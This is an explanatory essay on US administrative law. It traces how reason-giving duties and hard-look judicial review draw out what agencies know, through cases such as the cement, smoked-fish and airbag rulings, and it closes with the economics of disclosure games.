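# Reason-Giving Requirements and Hard-Look Review as Ways to Extract What Agencies Know

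## What does an agency have to put in writing before its rule can stand?

Reason-giving requirements legally oblige US federal agencies to explain their decisions in writing and support them with documents that outsiders can inspect. Courts enforce these duties through hard-look review, a demanding form of review in which judges examine whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, not whether they would have made the same choice. Both matter most in rulemaking, where agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) write regulations with the force of law.

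Congress delegates these decisions largely because agency staff know more about kilns or bacteria than legislators do, and can find out more. This difference in knowledge also makes the staff hard to check. Economists use the term *private information* for what one party to a decision knows and the other cannot observe. EPA had a contractor measure the dust leaving a Pennsylvania cement kiln in 1971 but did not publish the sampling method, so outsiders could not tell how good the measurements were. A *reviewer* is someone who must accept or reject an expert's proposal while knowing less than the expert, such as a judge hearing a challenge to a regulation or an official deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice.

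How much a reviewer can learn depends on what the expert offers. *Cheap talk* is a statement that takes no effort to make and that nobody can check, such as an agency's bare assurance that industry can meet a new limit. *Verifiable evidence* is information that its holder can withhold but cannot falsify without getting caught, such as a full test report whose calculations another engineer can redo. A *costly signal* is an action so burdensome that only someone who values the outcome enough would take it. If an agency spends two years of staff time documenting one rule, a judge can get some idea of how much its leaders want that rule, even if the judge cannot follow the chemistry.

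Requiring an agency to write down its reasons might extract what it knows in several ways. Others may be able to check the content. The resources the agency spends on producing it may also be informative. Publication lets people with opposing interests, who have their own experts and a strong motive to find mistakes, examine the reasons. A procedure can help in one of these ways without helping in the others.

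### One rule, from proposal to court

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic procedure, known as notice and comment. The agency must publish a notice that cites its legal authority and gives either the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. It must then let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering them, it must include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, and normally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Interpretive rules, policy statements, grants and benefits are exempt from these requirements, and an agency can skip them for good cause. The section does not require the agency to publish its data or respond to comments.

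EPA's 1971 limit on dust from new cement plants went through every stage. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulations, included a full chronology in its opinion in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The Clean Air Act required EPA to set standards that new plants could achieve with the best "adequately demonstrated" control system, taking cost into account, and to issue the final rule within 90 days of proposing it.

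In late April 1971 the contractor tested a kiln at the Dragon Cement plant in Northampton, Pennsylvania. EPA proposed its standard on August 3, with a Background Document that summarized some results but omitted the location and method of the one successful test on that type of kiln. More than 200 interested parties took part in the 45-day comment period. In October, EPA tested a second kiln in Oregon. Its emissions exceeded the proposed standard, but under a revised test method they were below 0.3 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into the kiln.

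EPA issued the final rule on December 16 with a limit of 0.30 pounds per ton. In a few sentences of explanation, it said that commenters had raised many questions about cost and capability, that it had looked into them, and that in the Administrator's judgment plants could meet the standards at reasonable cost. Apart from a general reference to tests and technical literature, EPA gave readers no way to verify these claims.

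The manufacturers went to court. In March 1972, with the case pending, EPA published a longer justification that relied mainly on the two kiln tests, and in mid-April it released the details. One manufacturer gave them to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had designed emission controls for cement plants. Striker concluded that the sampling at the Dragon plant was "grossly erroneous" and that the true figure was around 0.404 pounds per ton, not the 0.202 EPA had reported. The limit was 0.30, so if Striker was right, EPA's model kiln exceeded it by about a third. The court sent the record back in October 1972 so that EPA could respond. EPA added Striker's analysis to the file but wrote nothing about it.

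A court reviewing a rule can uphold it, vacate it (strike it down), or remand it, which means ordering the agency to supply better reasons or make a new decision. The D.C. Circuit remanded the standards. The judges said they might simply have reversed in a private lawsuit, but they saw the court and the agency as part of "a kind of partnership". After EPA responded, the same court upheld the standards in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train*.

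More than 200 parties commented in 1971, but none could have made Striker's objection because the summary they had did not contain the facts behind that objection. Striker may or may not have been right, but opposing experts could begin to test the claim only after EPA released the details, which it did under pressure from litigation.

### How a short duty became a long record

EPA's lawyers also argued that criticism of the kiln tests was irrelevant because the agency had not used them as the primary basis for the standards. But EPA's published statements had cited the tests as the basis, and the judges would not let counsel replace the agency's reasons with new ones. That principle goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943).

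Courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The Supreme Court applied this rule to an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the SEC was considering their plans to reorganize it. The SEC refused to let those shares convert into stock of the new company on the same terms as everyone else's, citing principles of fair dealing that it drew from court decisions. The Court found that those decisions did not go that far. The SEC also argued to the Court that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order. The majority accepted that this experience might have supported a stern rule, but the SEC had not relied on it when it issued the order.

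Appeals courts will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, but they are less generous with agencies. Congress gave the policy judgment to the agency, so a judge who fills in a missing reason is making the agency's decision.

Justice Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. "The Court can require the Commission to use more words", he wrote, but he found it hard to see how more words would illuminate anything, and he warned that requiring detailed findings before approving an agency's action could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae". Later events partly supported him. On remand the SEC reached the same result on different stated grounds, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it in a second *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, with Justice Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters, writing the opinion. Still, the doctrine stops government lawyers from waiting for the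 lawsuit and then picking whichever justification looks strongest.

Judges also need a record to check the reasons against, and in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) the Supreme Court held that this record is the material the agency had before it when it made the decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane interstate through a 342-acre park in Memphis. Federal statutes barred the funding if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and the Secretary had not explained why none did. When citizens' groups sued, the lower courts decided the case on affidavits the department had written for the litigation. The Supreme Court called the affidavits after-the-fact rationalizations and ordered a review of the full administrative record.

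The Court relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to review the whole record and set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The Justices wanted this review to be "searching and careful", but they forbade judges to substitute their own judgment for the agency's. They also gave officials a practical motive to write things down. If officials had made no findings at the time, the trial court could call them to testify about their reasons. If they had, challengers would need a strong showing of bad faith before they could question the officials. The Court did not hold that the law required formal findings, and the case concerned a funding decision, but courts reviewing rules soon adopted its approach to the record.

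The FDA's rule on smoked fish failed because the agency had kept its scientific data from commenters and left some of their most important objections unanswered. The agency proposed the rule in 1969 and issued it in 1970 to prevent botulism. It required processors to heat hot-smoked fish to 180°F for 30 minutes, or to 150°F if they used more salt. Nova Scotia Food Products, a processor, told the FDA that this heat would completely destroy certain kinds of fish as a product. A bureau of the Interior Department proposed setting separate requirements for each species. It also proposed combining lower temperatures with nitrite and salt, which the FDA had already accepted for chub. The FDA conceded that nobody had worked out adequate settings for each species and called its own settings the safest known, but it did not respond to the nitrite proposal or the warning about the product.

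When the government sued in 1976 to enforce the rule, no record existed. The FDA put one together from its files and the memories of the people who had taken part. The record included scientific studies that the agency had never shown to commenters.

In *U.S. v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found two faults in an FDA rulemaking. The FDA had invited comment on a scientific question without disclosing the science, which the judges thought close to refusing comment altogether. It had also left "vital questions, raised by comments which are of cogent materiality, completely unanswered". Those questions were serious, because all eight botulism cases in the trial record attributed to smoked whitefish between 1899 and 1964 came from vacuum-packed fish, and the industry had since given up vacuum-packing. The court accepted that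 the FDA might knowingly sacrifice whitefish sales to public health, but said it would have to acknowledge doing so. Because this was an enforcement suit, the judges could not send the rule back for further comment, so they held it invalid for whitefish that was not vacuum-packed and ordered the government's complaint dismissed.

These duties bind challengers too. Nova Scotia wanted to show at trial that the FDA's experiments had used ground fish injected with millions of spores, far more than occur in nature. The appeals court agreed that this evidence had to stay out because the agency had already had the issue before it. In the cement case, the D.C. Circuit said that manufacturers could ordinarily raise only points they had put to EPA, and that a comment had to show why an alleged error might matter before the agency could be faulted for not responding. A company that knows something useful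 therefore has to disclose it during the comment period or risk being unable to use it in court. This is fair only if the agency has disclosed its own data first, and Nova Scotia had no chance to criticize the spore experiments during the comment period.

### The limit on what judges may add

Some judges went on to demand more elaborate hearings. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed a D.C. Circuit decision that had faulted the procedures behind an Atomic Energy Commission rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. The Court held that, beyond what statutes require, the choice of procedure belongs basically to the agency, and courts should not be "engrafting their own notions of proper procedures" onto it. Drawing on an older precedent, it reasoned that agencies know the industries they regulate and can design procedures to suit them better than courts can.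 Cooley Howarth (1984), in *Informal Agency Rulemaking and the Courts*, read the decision as an attempt to rein in intrusive judicial supervision. The decision remains the law. In 2015 the Court struck down another judge-made requirement, that agencies use notice and comment for certain changes to interpretive rules.

After *Vermont Yankee*, the duty to answer important comments has firmer legal support than the duty to publish data, though both come from the cement and fish cases. The duty to answer comments can rest on section 706, since a decision that ignores a serious objection looks unreasoned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), courts may treat an inadequate reply to significant comments as arbitrary, and in 2024 the Supreme Court halted an EPA air-pollution rule during litigation on that ground. The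 duty to publish data is harder to justify because it looks more like an extra procedural step, and section 553 does not mention it. The best defense is that commenters cannot usefully criticize evidence they have not seen, so disclosure is part of any real opportunity to comment.

In practice, the limit affects the form of the proceeding more than the length of the record. A court cannot order cross-examination that no statute provides for, but it can still reject a rule whose record does not support it, under the test the Supreme Court set out in *State Farm* (1983). According to the Congressional Research Service, courts typically remand or invalidate a rule that is inadequately explained. An agency that wants its rule to survive will therefore build a long record even if no court orders it to.

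### Procedures as political control

The political scientist Mathew McCubbins and the economists Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained these procedures as a means of political control, rather than as a way to get better-informed and better-reasoned rules, in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). In their account, the coalition of legislators that passed the statute, and the groups behind them, worry that the agency will drift away from the deal they struck. Correcting the agency afterwards is difficult because the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, and one of them may prefer the new policy.

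Procedures let politicians influence an agency's decisions in advance. Public notice stops the agency from presenting them with a finished policy, and the comment period gives affected groups time to organize and complain to their representatives. Rules about who may take part and who carries the burden of proof can tilt decisions toward the groups that the coalition behind the law meant to favor. If those groups' wishes change later, the agency learns this from them, so Congress need not pass a new law.

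The fish case gives some support for this. Congress had let the FDA make most rules informally but required a hearing and "substantial evidence" for rules under certain listed sections, so it did adjust the burden by subject. But section 553 applies to agencies across the government and was not designed for any particular beneficiary, and judges added the heaviest duties, disclosing data and replying to comments, decades after the enacting coalition had dispersed. The political account explains the differences between statutes better than it explains the growth of the record.

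The two accounts can also both be true of one procedure. *Participation, process and policy* (Gailmard and Patty 2016), a formal model of why an agency would disclose evidence, finds that court review can produce informed rules while participation tilts them toward groups with access to the process. The accounts differ over what counts as a failure. A docket full of submissions from one industry is a defect if comment periods exist to inform the agency, but it is what Congress intended if they exist to protect the coalition that wrote the law and that industry belonged to it.

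## What do courts look for when they take a "hard look"?

Judges can read the same record strictly or loosely, and section 706 gives them little guidance beyond the words "arbitrary" and "capricious". Before Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, courts applying those words required very little of an agency. In *Pacific States Box & Basket v. White* (1935), a manufacturer challenged an Oregon agency's standards for fruit and vegetable containers. The Supreme Court upheld the standards because the Justices could think of plausible reasons for them, such as helping buyers see the condition of the berries. The agency did not have to give any findings or reasons of its own. Amy Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, treats the case as typical of its time.

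Under a test like that, officials can keep everything they know to themselves, and the challenger has to show that no conceivable set of facts would justify the rule. Courts began to ask for more in the 1960s, as agencies made more of their policy through notice and comment and judges came to worry that regulated industries had captured their regulators.

### Who takes the hard look

The phrase "hard look" goes back at least to 1969 and Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit. WAIT, a Chicago radio station that could broadcast only by day, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to waive its rules so that it could also broadcast at night. The FCC returned the application as unacceptable because it would violate the rules that WAIT wanted waived. In *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the FCC without deciding who was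 right. When the case returned in 1972, the court recalled that it had needed to be satisfied that the agency had taken a "hard look".

The agency, then, was supposed to take the hard look. Leventhal (1970), in *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, explained what would make a court doubt that it had. The case ended a sixteen-year fight over Channel 5 in Boston, which a company owned by the publisher of the *Boston Herald-Traveler* had run since 1957. While the original license was pending, Robert Choate of that company had lunch twice with the FCC's chairman, which the FCC later judged an attempt at influence. In 1969 the FCC gave the channel to a rival group, overruling its own hearing examiner, who had favored the newspaper's company on its broadcasting record.

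Leventhal thought that these contacts, the overruled examiner and the FCC's shifting policy on license renewals all called for extra vigilance. A court should step in, he wrote, when it becomes aware, "especially from a combination of danger signals", that the agency has not really engaged with the main problems. If the agency has engaged with them, the court should affirm even if it would have decided differently. The FCC won because it had shown that it knew what the examiner thought and had explained why it disagreed.

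Lawyers now mostly use the phrase for something the court does, rather than the agency. *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making*, an essay by the law professor Eric Claeys in The Regulatory Review, has a subtitle about a doctrine that requires "courts to take a hard look". This change matters because a judge who takes the hard look personally may be tempted to evaluate the agency's conclusions, instead of stopping once satisfied that the agency studied the problem carefully. But Leventhal did not keep the two tasks entirely apart. He expected judges to study even the technical evidence, because otherwise they could not tell whether the agency had exercised its judgment.

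### Seatbelts and airbags

The Supreme Court adopted a demanding version of the test in a case about car safety. The Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars in 1967, but too few people wore them. The department therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. After a decade of proposals, delays and reversals, it issued a rule in 1977 that required passive restraints in all new cars by model year 1984 and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts attached to the car door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

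A new administration reopened the question in February 1981, citing the car industry's difficulties, and NHTSA repealed the requirement that October. NHTSA's view of the technology had not changed, but manufacturers' plans had. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, whereas manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts would detach easily, and a detached belt would give no protection until someone refastened it. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use, and the appeals court later put the rise needed to justify the cost at 13 points. The rule would cost about $1 billion to carry out, and NHTSA feared that the public would resent paying for something that did not work.

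State Farm and other insurers sued. Justice White wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm Mut. Auto* (1983) (*State Farm*). The car makers argued that repealing a rule should get only the light review courts give a decision not to regulate. White disagreed, because the safety statute treats revoking a standard like establishing one. An agency that changes course must give a reasoned analysis of the change.

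White then set out the test. The agency has to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to the choice it made. A rule normally fails on any of four grounds:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It ignored an important aspect of the problem altogether.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
- The decision is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

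White discussed airbags and seat belts separately rather than going through the four grounds one by one, and he relied on some grounds much more than others.

All nine Justices agreed that NHTSA had ignored an important aspect of the problem, which was enough to defeat the repeal. If detachable belts would not work, NHTSA could have required airbags, which the existing rule already approved. The agency repeated in its 1981 analysis that airbag technology was sound and effective, but its explanation for the repeal did not mention an airbags-only rule. The industry's lawyers told the Court that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might react badly, but under the *Chenery* principle these reasons did not count because NHTSA had not relied on them. White added that agencies need not discuss every alternative that anyone can imagine, but airbags were already an option within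 the rule that NHTSA was repealing.

A judge can find this kind of fault without knowing how an airbag works, because it is enough to know that the option existed, that it mattered and that the agency never discussed it. The insurers had every reason to point out all three.

Whether NHTSA's explanation contradicted the evidence was a closer question. Surveys showed that belt use had more than doubled among drivers whose cars had automatic belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars also had an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the belts were fastened, and because their buyers were not typical. White deferred to the agency's expertise on that judgment. But without the surveys, NHTSA had no reliable evidence in either direction, and it still predicted little gain. It had overlooked inertia, which its own studies had found to be an important reason why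 people did not wear belts. A manual belt must be fastened on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. The 20% to 50% of motorists who already wore belts some of the time might well leave an automatic belt attached.

Five Justices held that NHTSA had not connected the facts to its choice, faulting a gap in its reasoning more than an outright contradiction. They came closer to finding a contradiction in how NHTSA treated a nondetachable belt that would spool out to let people escape. NHTSA had rejected this belt together with the unpopular ignition interlock, for fear that people would feel trapped and object. But in 1978 it had accepted that people could easily get out of such a belt, and it did not explain why it now thought otherwise.

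Justice Rehnquist and three others dissented only on detachable belts. They thought NHTSA could reasonably distrust the surveys and conclude that a small increase in belt use was not worth the money. Rehnquist also thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess costs and benefits, as long as it stayed within the limits Congress set.

The majority did not rely on the other two grounds. It did not find that NHTSA had relied on a forbidden factor. Cost was a proper consideration, although Congress had meant safety to come first. The majority also did not call the prediction about belts too implausible to be a product of expertise. White accepted that an agency may repeal a safety standard because of serious uncertainty, if the record supports the uncertainty and the agency explains it.

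The Court sent the matter back without ordering airbags. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation then again required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. Unlike the SEC after *Chenery*, the department changed its decision, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether the need for better reasons or a change in politics caused this.

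Much of the evidence that the insurers could cite against NHTSA came from the agency's own documents, including its 1977 estimate, a July 1980 progress report that predicted 9,000 more lives saved each year, and the 1981 analysis that endorsed airbags. Officials appointed in 1981 could change the policy but could not remove those documents from the record.

### How strict the test is now

Since 1983 the Supreme Court has varied in how much it demands of agencies. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it upheld the FCC's new policy on isolated expletives in broadcasts and said that a change of policy need not face stricter review than a new policy. An agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons, but it does not have to convince judges that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It owes a more detailed explanation if its new findings contradict its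 old ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Eric Bolinder's *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026) adds that, under *Fox*, an agency may lose for neglecting data it could readily get, but judges cannot fault it for lacking data nobody could obtain.

The FCC won again in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), over its decision to loosen limits on media ownership. The Court asked only that the decision be "reasonable and reasonably explained". Although this standard is lenient, the Court still spent several pages on which data the agency had and had not been able to consult, as Wildermuth notes.

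In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court was much less forgiving. States must control ozone pollution that drifts across their borders. EPA proposed to reject the plans of 23 states and impose a single federal plan on all of them. It based the emission limits on the point where further spending on controls brought diminishing returns. Commenters pointed out that some states might drop out and that EPA would then have to redo its analysis. Litigation soon removed some states, at least temporarily. EPA issued the plan anyway and added a clause to keep it in force for whichever states remained.

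The Court voted five to four to stop EPA from enforcing the plan while the lawsuit continued. The majority said the clause proved EPA had noticed the problem, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the answer was in the record. EPA had based its limits on nationwide data about each industry, so the number of states in the plan probably didn't affect them. The majority replied that if the government had such an argument, it had not made it.

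The disagreement is about how much work the reader should have to do. Under *State Farm*, judges should uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning, despite the *Chenery* principle. Barrett traced that reasoning through the supporting documents, while the majority wanted the answer in the final rule. The majority's approach makes it easier for an outsider to verify that the agency dealt with an objection, but it is hard on an agency that received thousands of comments and misjudged the importance of one.

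In 2025 the Court moved the other way twice. *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments* concerned the FDA's refusal to let companies sell certain flavored e-cigarettes. The FDA had told manufacturers in 2019 that it would not require long-term studies. Under an internal FDA memorandum from July 2021, an application had a "fatal flaw" if it included neither a randomized trial nor a study that followed the same users over time. A memorandum of August 17 relaxed this requirement, but the FDA withdrew that memorandum eight days later, just before denying the applications.

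The companies said that the FDA had changed its position without warning. All the Justices agreed that the FDA had not changed its position on the scientific evidence, so the companies lost that argument before a court had to weigh any explanation. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), in their casebook update *Federal Administrative Law*, note that the opinion turned the old rule against unexplained reversals into a more formal two-step test. The FDA did concede that it had changed its position on the importance of companies' marketing plans, and the Justices sent that point back to the appeals court to decide whether the error was harmless.

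The Court itself described the FDA as unable or unwilling to say clearly what applicants had to provide. If an agency must explain a change only when it departs from a recognizable position, it may have an awkward incentive to keep its guidance vague so that it has less to explain later.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* went further toward deference. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a new railroad line in Utah after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit struck down the approval because it wanted more analysis of the oil drilling and refining that the line would affect. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the National Environmental Policy Act requires a report but not any particular decision, so judges should defer heavily to the agency on which effects to study and in how much detail. The Court complained that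 judges had turned a modest procedural duty into a way for opponents to delay or stop construction.

Agencies have mostly lost when judges could name something the agency had left out. NHTSA did not discuss airbags, EPA did not answer the comment about states dropping out, and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) EPA had decided to regulate power plants without considering the cost. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), however, the agency lost because the Court did not believe its explanation, even though the Court found it reasonable. Wildermuth suggests that the Justices instead decided the 2019 and 2024 cases as they did because something about the agency's conduct struck them as not quite right.

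### Do judges assess the reasons or the policy?

Anyone can check whether an agency left out an answer, but a judge has to decide whether the omission was important, and judges' politics seem to affect that decision. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (circulated in 2007, published in 2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied how federal judges voted in arbitrariness cases. Bolinder reports that Democratic appointees were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and the reverse was true of Republican appointees. The tendency was stronger when a judge sat with colleagues appointed by the same party. The appointing president's party was a "fairly good predictor" of a judge's vote. Miles and Sunstein did not conclude that judges were simply voting their politics, but they thought the results strengthened the case for softer review.

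If judges responded only to the quality of the reasons, Democratic and Republican appointees should have upheld roughly the same decisions. Worse explanations from one party's agencies could lead all judges to reject more of that party's decisions, but would not make the two groups of judges react in opposite ways. Reasons may still have some effect, since a judge may forgive a weak explanation for a policy he or she likes but reject a terrible one.

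Earlier work on the D.C. Circuit raised similar doubts. In 1997 Richard Revesz published a study of 250 of that court's decisions. The administrative law scholar Richard Pierce wrote in 2000 that the results raised serious questions about whether the duty to give reasons could achieve its purposes. He now argues, however, for keeping the duty strong.

Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016) that the Supreme Court practices a thin form of review, in which an agency needs only to act on reasons, and that lower courts mostly do the same. They counted 64 arbitrariness challenges that the Court had decided on the merits since *State Farm*. Agencies lost 13% of them, or 8% after setting aside cases in which the agency also lost on its reading of the statute. The lower figure amounts to about five losses in more than thirty years. In their view, most of the losses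 involved an agency that had refused to act or had based its decision on something unrelated to the statute.

The figures are consistent with their argument but do not prove it. Agencies know the test and write their rules to pass it, so a high success rate could mean either that courts require little or that agencies have learned to meet their requirements. The Supreme Court also chooses its cases, and the appeals courts, where party made such a difference, decide far more cases. And the count ends before 2019, when the Court's reviews became more searching, at least for a while.

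### The dispute over keeping the test

In January 2026, The Regulatory Review held an online debate, *The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review*, on whether the Court should keep the test. Pierce wrote the lead essay, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*. Robert Glicksman would keep the duty but separate its procedural side from the question of whether a policy is itself arbitrary. William Buzbee wanted courts to enforce the duty rigorously, and Claeys doubted that it should survive.

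Pierce and Claeys agree that the statute's text gives the modern test little support, because "arbitrary" and "capricious" meant something much weaker in 1946. Both use the container case as an example. Pierce also quotes a 2008 opinion in which Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the duty to disclose technical data, which goes back to the cement case, stands "on a shaky legal foundation". Kavanaugh applied the duty because circuit precedent bound him, but that precedent does not bind him on the Supreme Court, where he now sits.

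Pierce defends the test for its effects. He argues that Congress can no longer pass compromise laws, so presidents act alone, and each one tries to undo what the last one did. The government used to change its legal position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study found as many as 20 changes in three years. Pierce wants courts to allow large changes only when a president can support them with reasons and evidence. He would apply this requirement to presidents' own decisions, although he concedes that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president and that no other statute imposes the duty.

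Claeys replies that voters are supposed to settle these questions, and that hard-look review stops the winners of elections from doing what they promised. His example is President Trump's 2025 order to halt new approvals of wind projects. Eighteen states sued, and in December a federal district court set the order aside. The departments had offered no justification except the president's directive. Under the 1935 test, the order would have stood if a judge could imagine any facts to support it. Claeys suspects that courts now do more harm by striking down defensible policies they dislike than they would by letting some truly arbitrary ones through. The voting studies give him some support, but he has no measure of either kind of harm.

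The president's directive shows a reviewer what the president wants but gives no information about wind turbines. If the halt depended on facts, such as harm to fisheries or to the electricity supply, then the departments knew things that the court and the public did not, and accepting the directive as a sufficient reason would let them withhold that knowledge. If it depended only on what kind of energy voters prefer, the departments had little hidden expertise to extract. Most disputes of this kind involve both facts and preferences, and officials who would rather not defend the facts can always say that they were making a value judgment.

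In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of many independent agencies from dismissal without cause. The case did not concern hard-look review, but the president can now fire more agency heads at will, so courts will probably see more agency decisions that rest mainly on instructions from the White House.

Bolinder wants courts to review agencies' legal interpretations more strictly and their policy choices more leniently. Under the Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Bolinder wants them to do this first, and only then ask whether the agency used its discretion arbitrarily. At that second step, Bolinder would have them strike down a decision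 only if it is irrational, unexplained or malicious. *Seven County* illustrates this division, with the Court deciding what it means for a report to be "detailed" and the agency deciding which details to include.

Bolinder thinks that the Court stated the right test in *State Farm* but misapplied it to detachable belts. He considers NHTSA's explanation barely adequate and thinks the majority should have accepted it. He does not object to the ruling on airbags. Under his version, agencies would therefore still have to put their reasons in writing, and courts would still catch an agency that ignored an obvious alternative. His version would give up the closer questioning about inertia and belt use, in which the majority tested NHTSA's prediction against the agency's own studies. Claeys's return to the practice of 1946 would give up much more, since an agency could win without having written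 down any reason.

Questions of law and policy can be hard to separate. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the statute required EPA to regulate if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The Court held that ignoring cost was arbitrary, but the same fault could equally count as a misreading of those words. Justice Thomas, concurring, questioned whether EPA could hold such a broad power at all. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court decided only the legal question. It ruled six to three that a power to "regulate" imports did not let the president impose tariffs, so it never had to consider whether he had good reasons for them.

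Wildermuth expects many fights over statutes to shift to the limits of what Congress delegated. She also expects many disputes that courts once decided under *Chevron* to become arbitrariness cases, and she finds no clear signal of how strict the Court will be in them. The Justices have lately tried to read the Administrative Procedure Act as lawyers did when Congress passed it, but scholars who favor that method disagree about hard-look review. Some think it contradicts the statute, while others think Congress used a vague phrase in 1946 and left judges to work out what it required.

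## Why would an agency put evidence on the record that it could keep to itself?

Judges review a record that the agency puts together. In the cement and fish cases, EPA and the FDA both kept test data from commenters, and outsiders learned the details only because someone went to court. In 1981 two economists separately published an argument that an agency would disclose its unfavorable evidence even if it doubted anyone would sue, though such an agency seems to have every reason to publish only the favorable evidence.

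### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and buyers who do not. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can check his claims for free after the sale and hold him to them. Grossman's example is a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, buyers reason that a seller with three apples would have written "at least three", and they conclude that the box is empty. If he writes "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers always assume the worst quality consistent with the label, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. This holds even if he has no competitors.

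Kevin Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the process with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and each student can show a transcript or not. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, outsiders will estimate everyone else at 2.9, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 do better by showing theirs too. The estimate for the rest then falls to 2.45, which leads another group to show theirs. This *unraveling*, as economists call it, continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing to gain from showing a transcript.

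*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) named such encounters persuasion games and gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. In another, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can report or hide each one but cannot misstate any. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. The salesman can always reveal all his data, so he will never send a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product's quality than the full data would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low, and since a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, it cannot be too high either.

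By this argument, a judge who knows of a kiln test but sees no description of its method should assume the worst method consistent with what EPA did publish. Agencies with careful tests would then publish their methods so that judges don't assume their tests were careless. This works without a disclosure order, as long as the judge consistently holds silence against the agency.

### What the argument needs

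To draw out evidence an agency could withhold, the reviewer has to know that the evidence exists. Milgrom admitted that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which judges can rarely do with an agency.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts that would not help competitors. One explanation is that shareholders cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one cannot prove it. Silence could then mean bad news or no news. Firms whose managers have no news are average as a group, so shareholders value silent firms more highly than they would if silence always meant bad news, which lets managers with bad news hide it.

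Smith gives a formula for how many will hide. Let *p* be the chance that someone has no information, *μ* the overall average and *F(T)* the share of people below some level *T*. If everyone who is informed and below *T* stays silent, outsiders estimate a silent person's quality as

(*pμ* + (1 − *p*) × *F(T)* × average quality below *T*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *F(T)*).

The cutoff is the *T* that equals this estimate, because a person exactly there does equally well by speaking or staying silent. If half the students in Smith's example have no transcript to show, the cutoff is about 2.83, and 41% of those with one hide it. If only one student in ten has none, the cutoff is still 2.48, and about a quarter of the rest hide theirs. So even a small doubt about whether evidence exists lets people hide a good deal of bad evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the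 same failure in several later models, in which outsiders don't know how much evidence the sender holds and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

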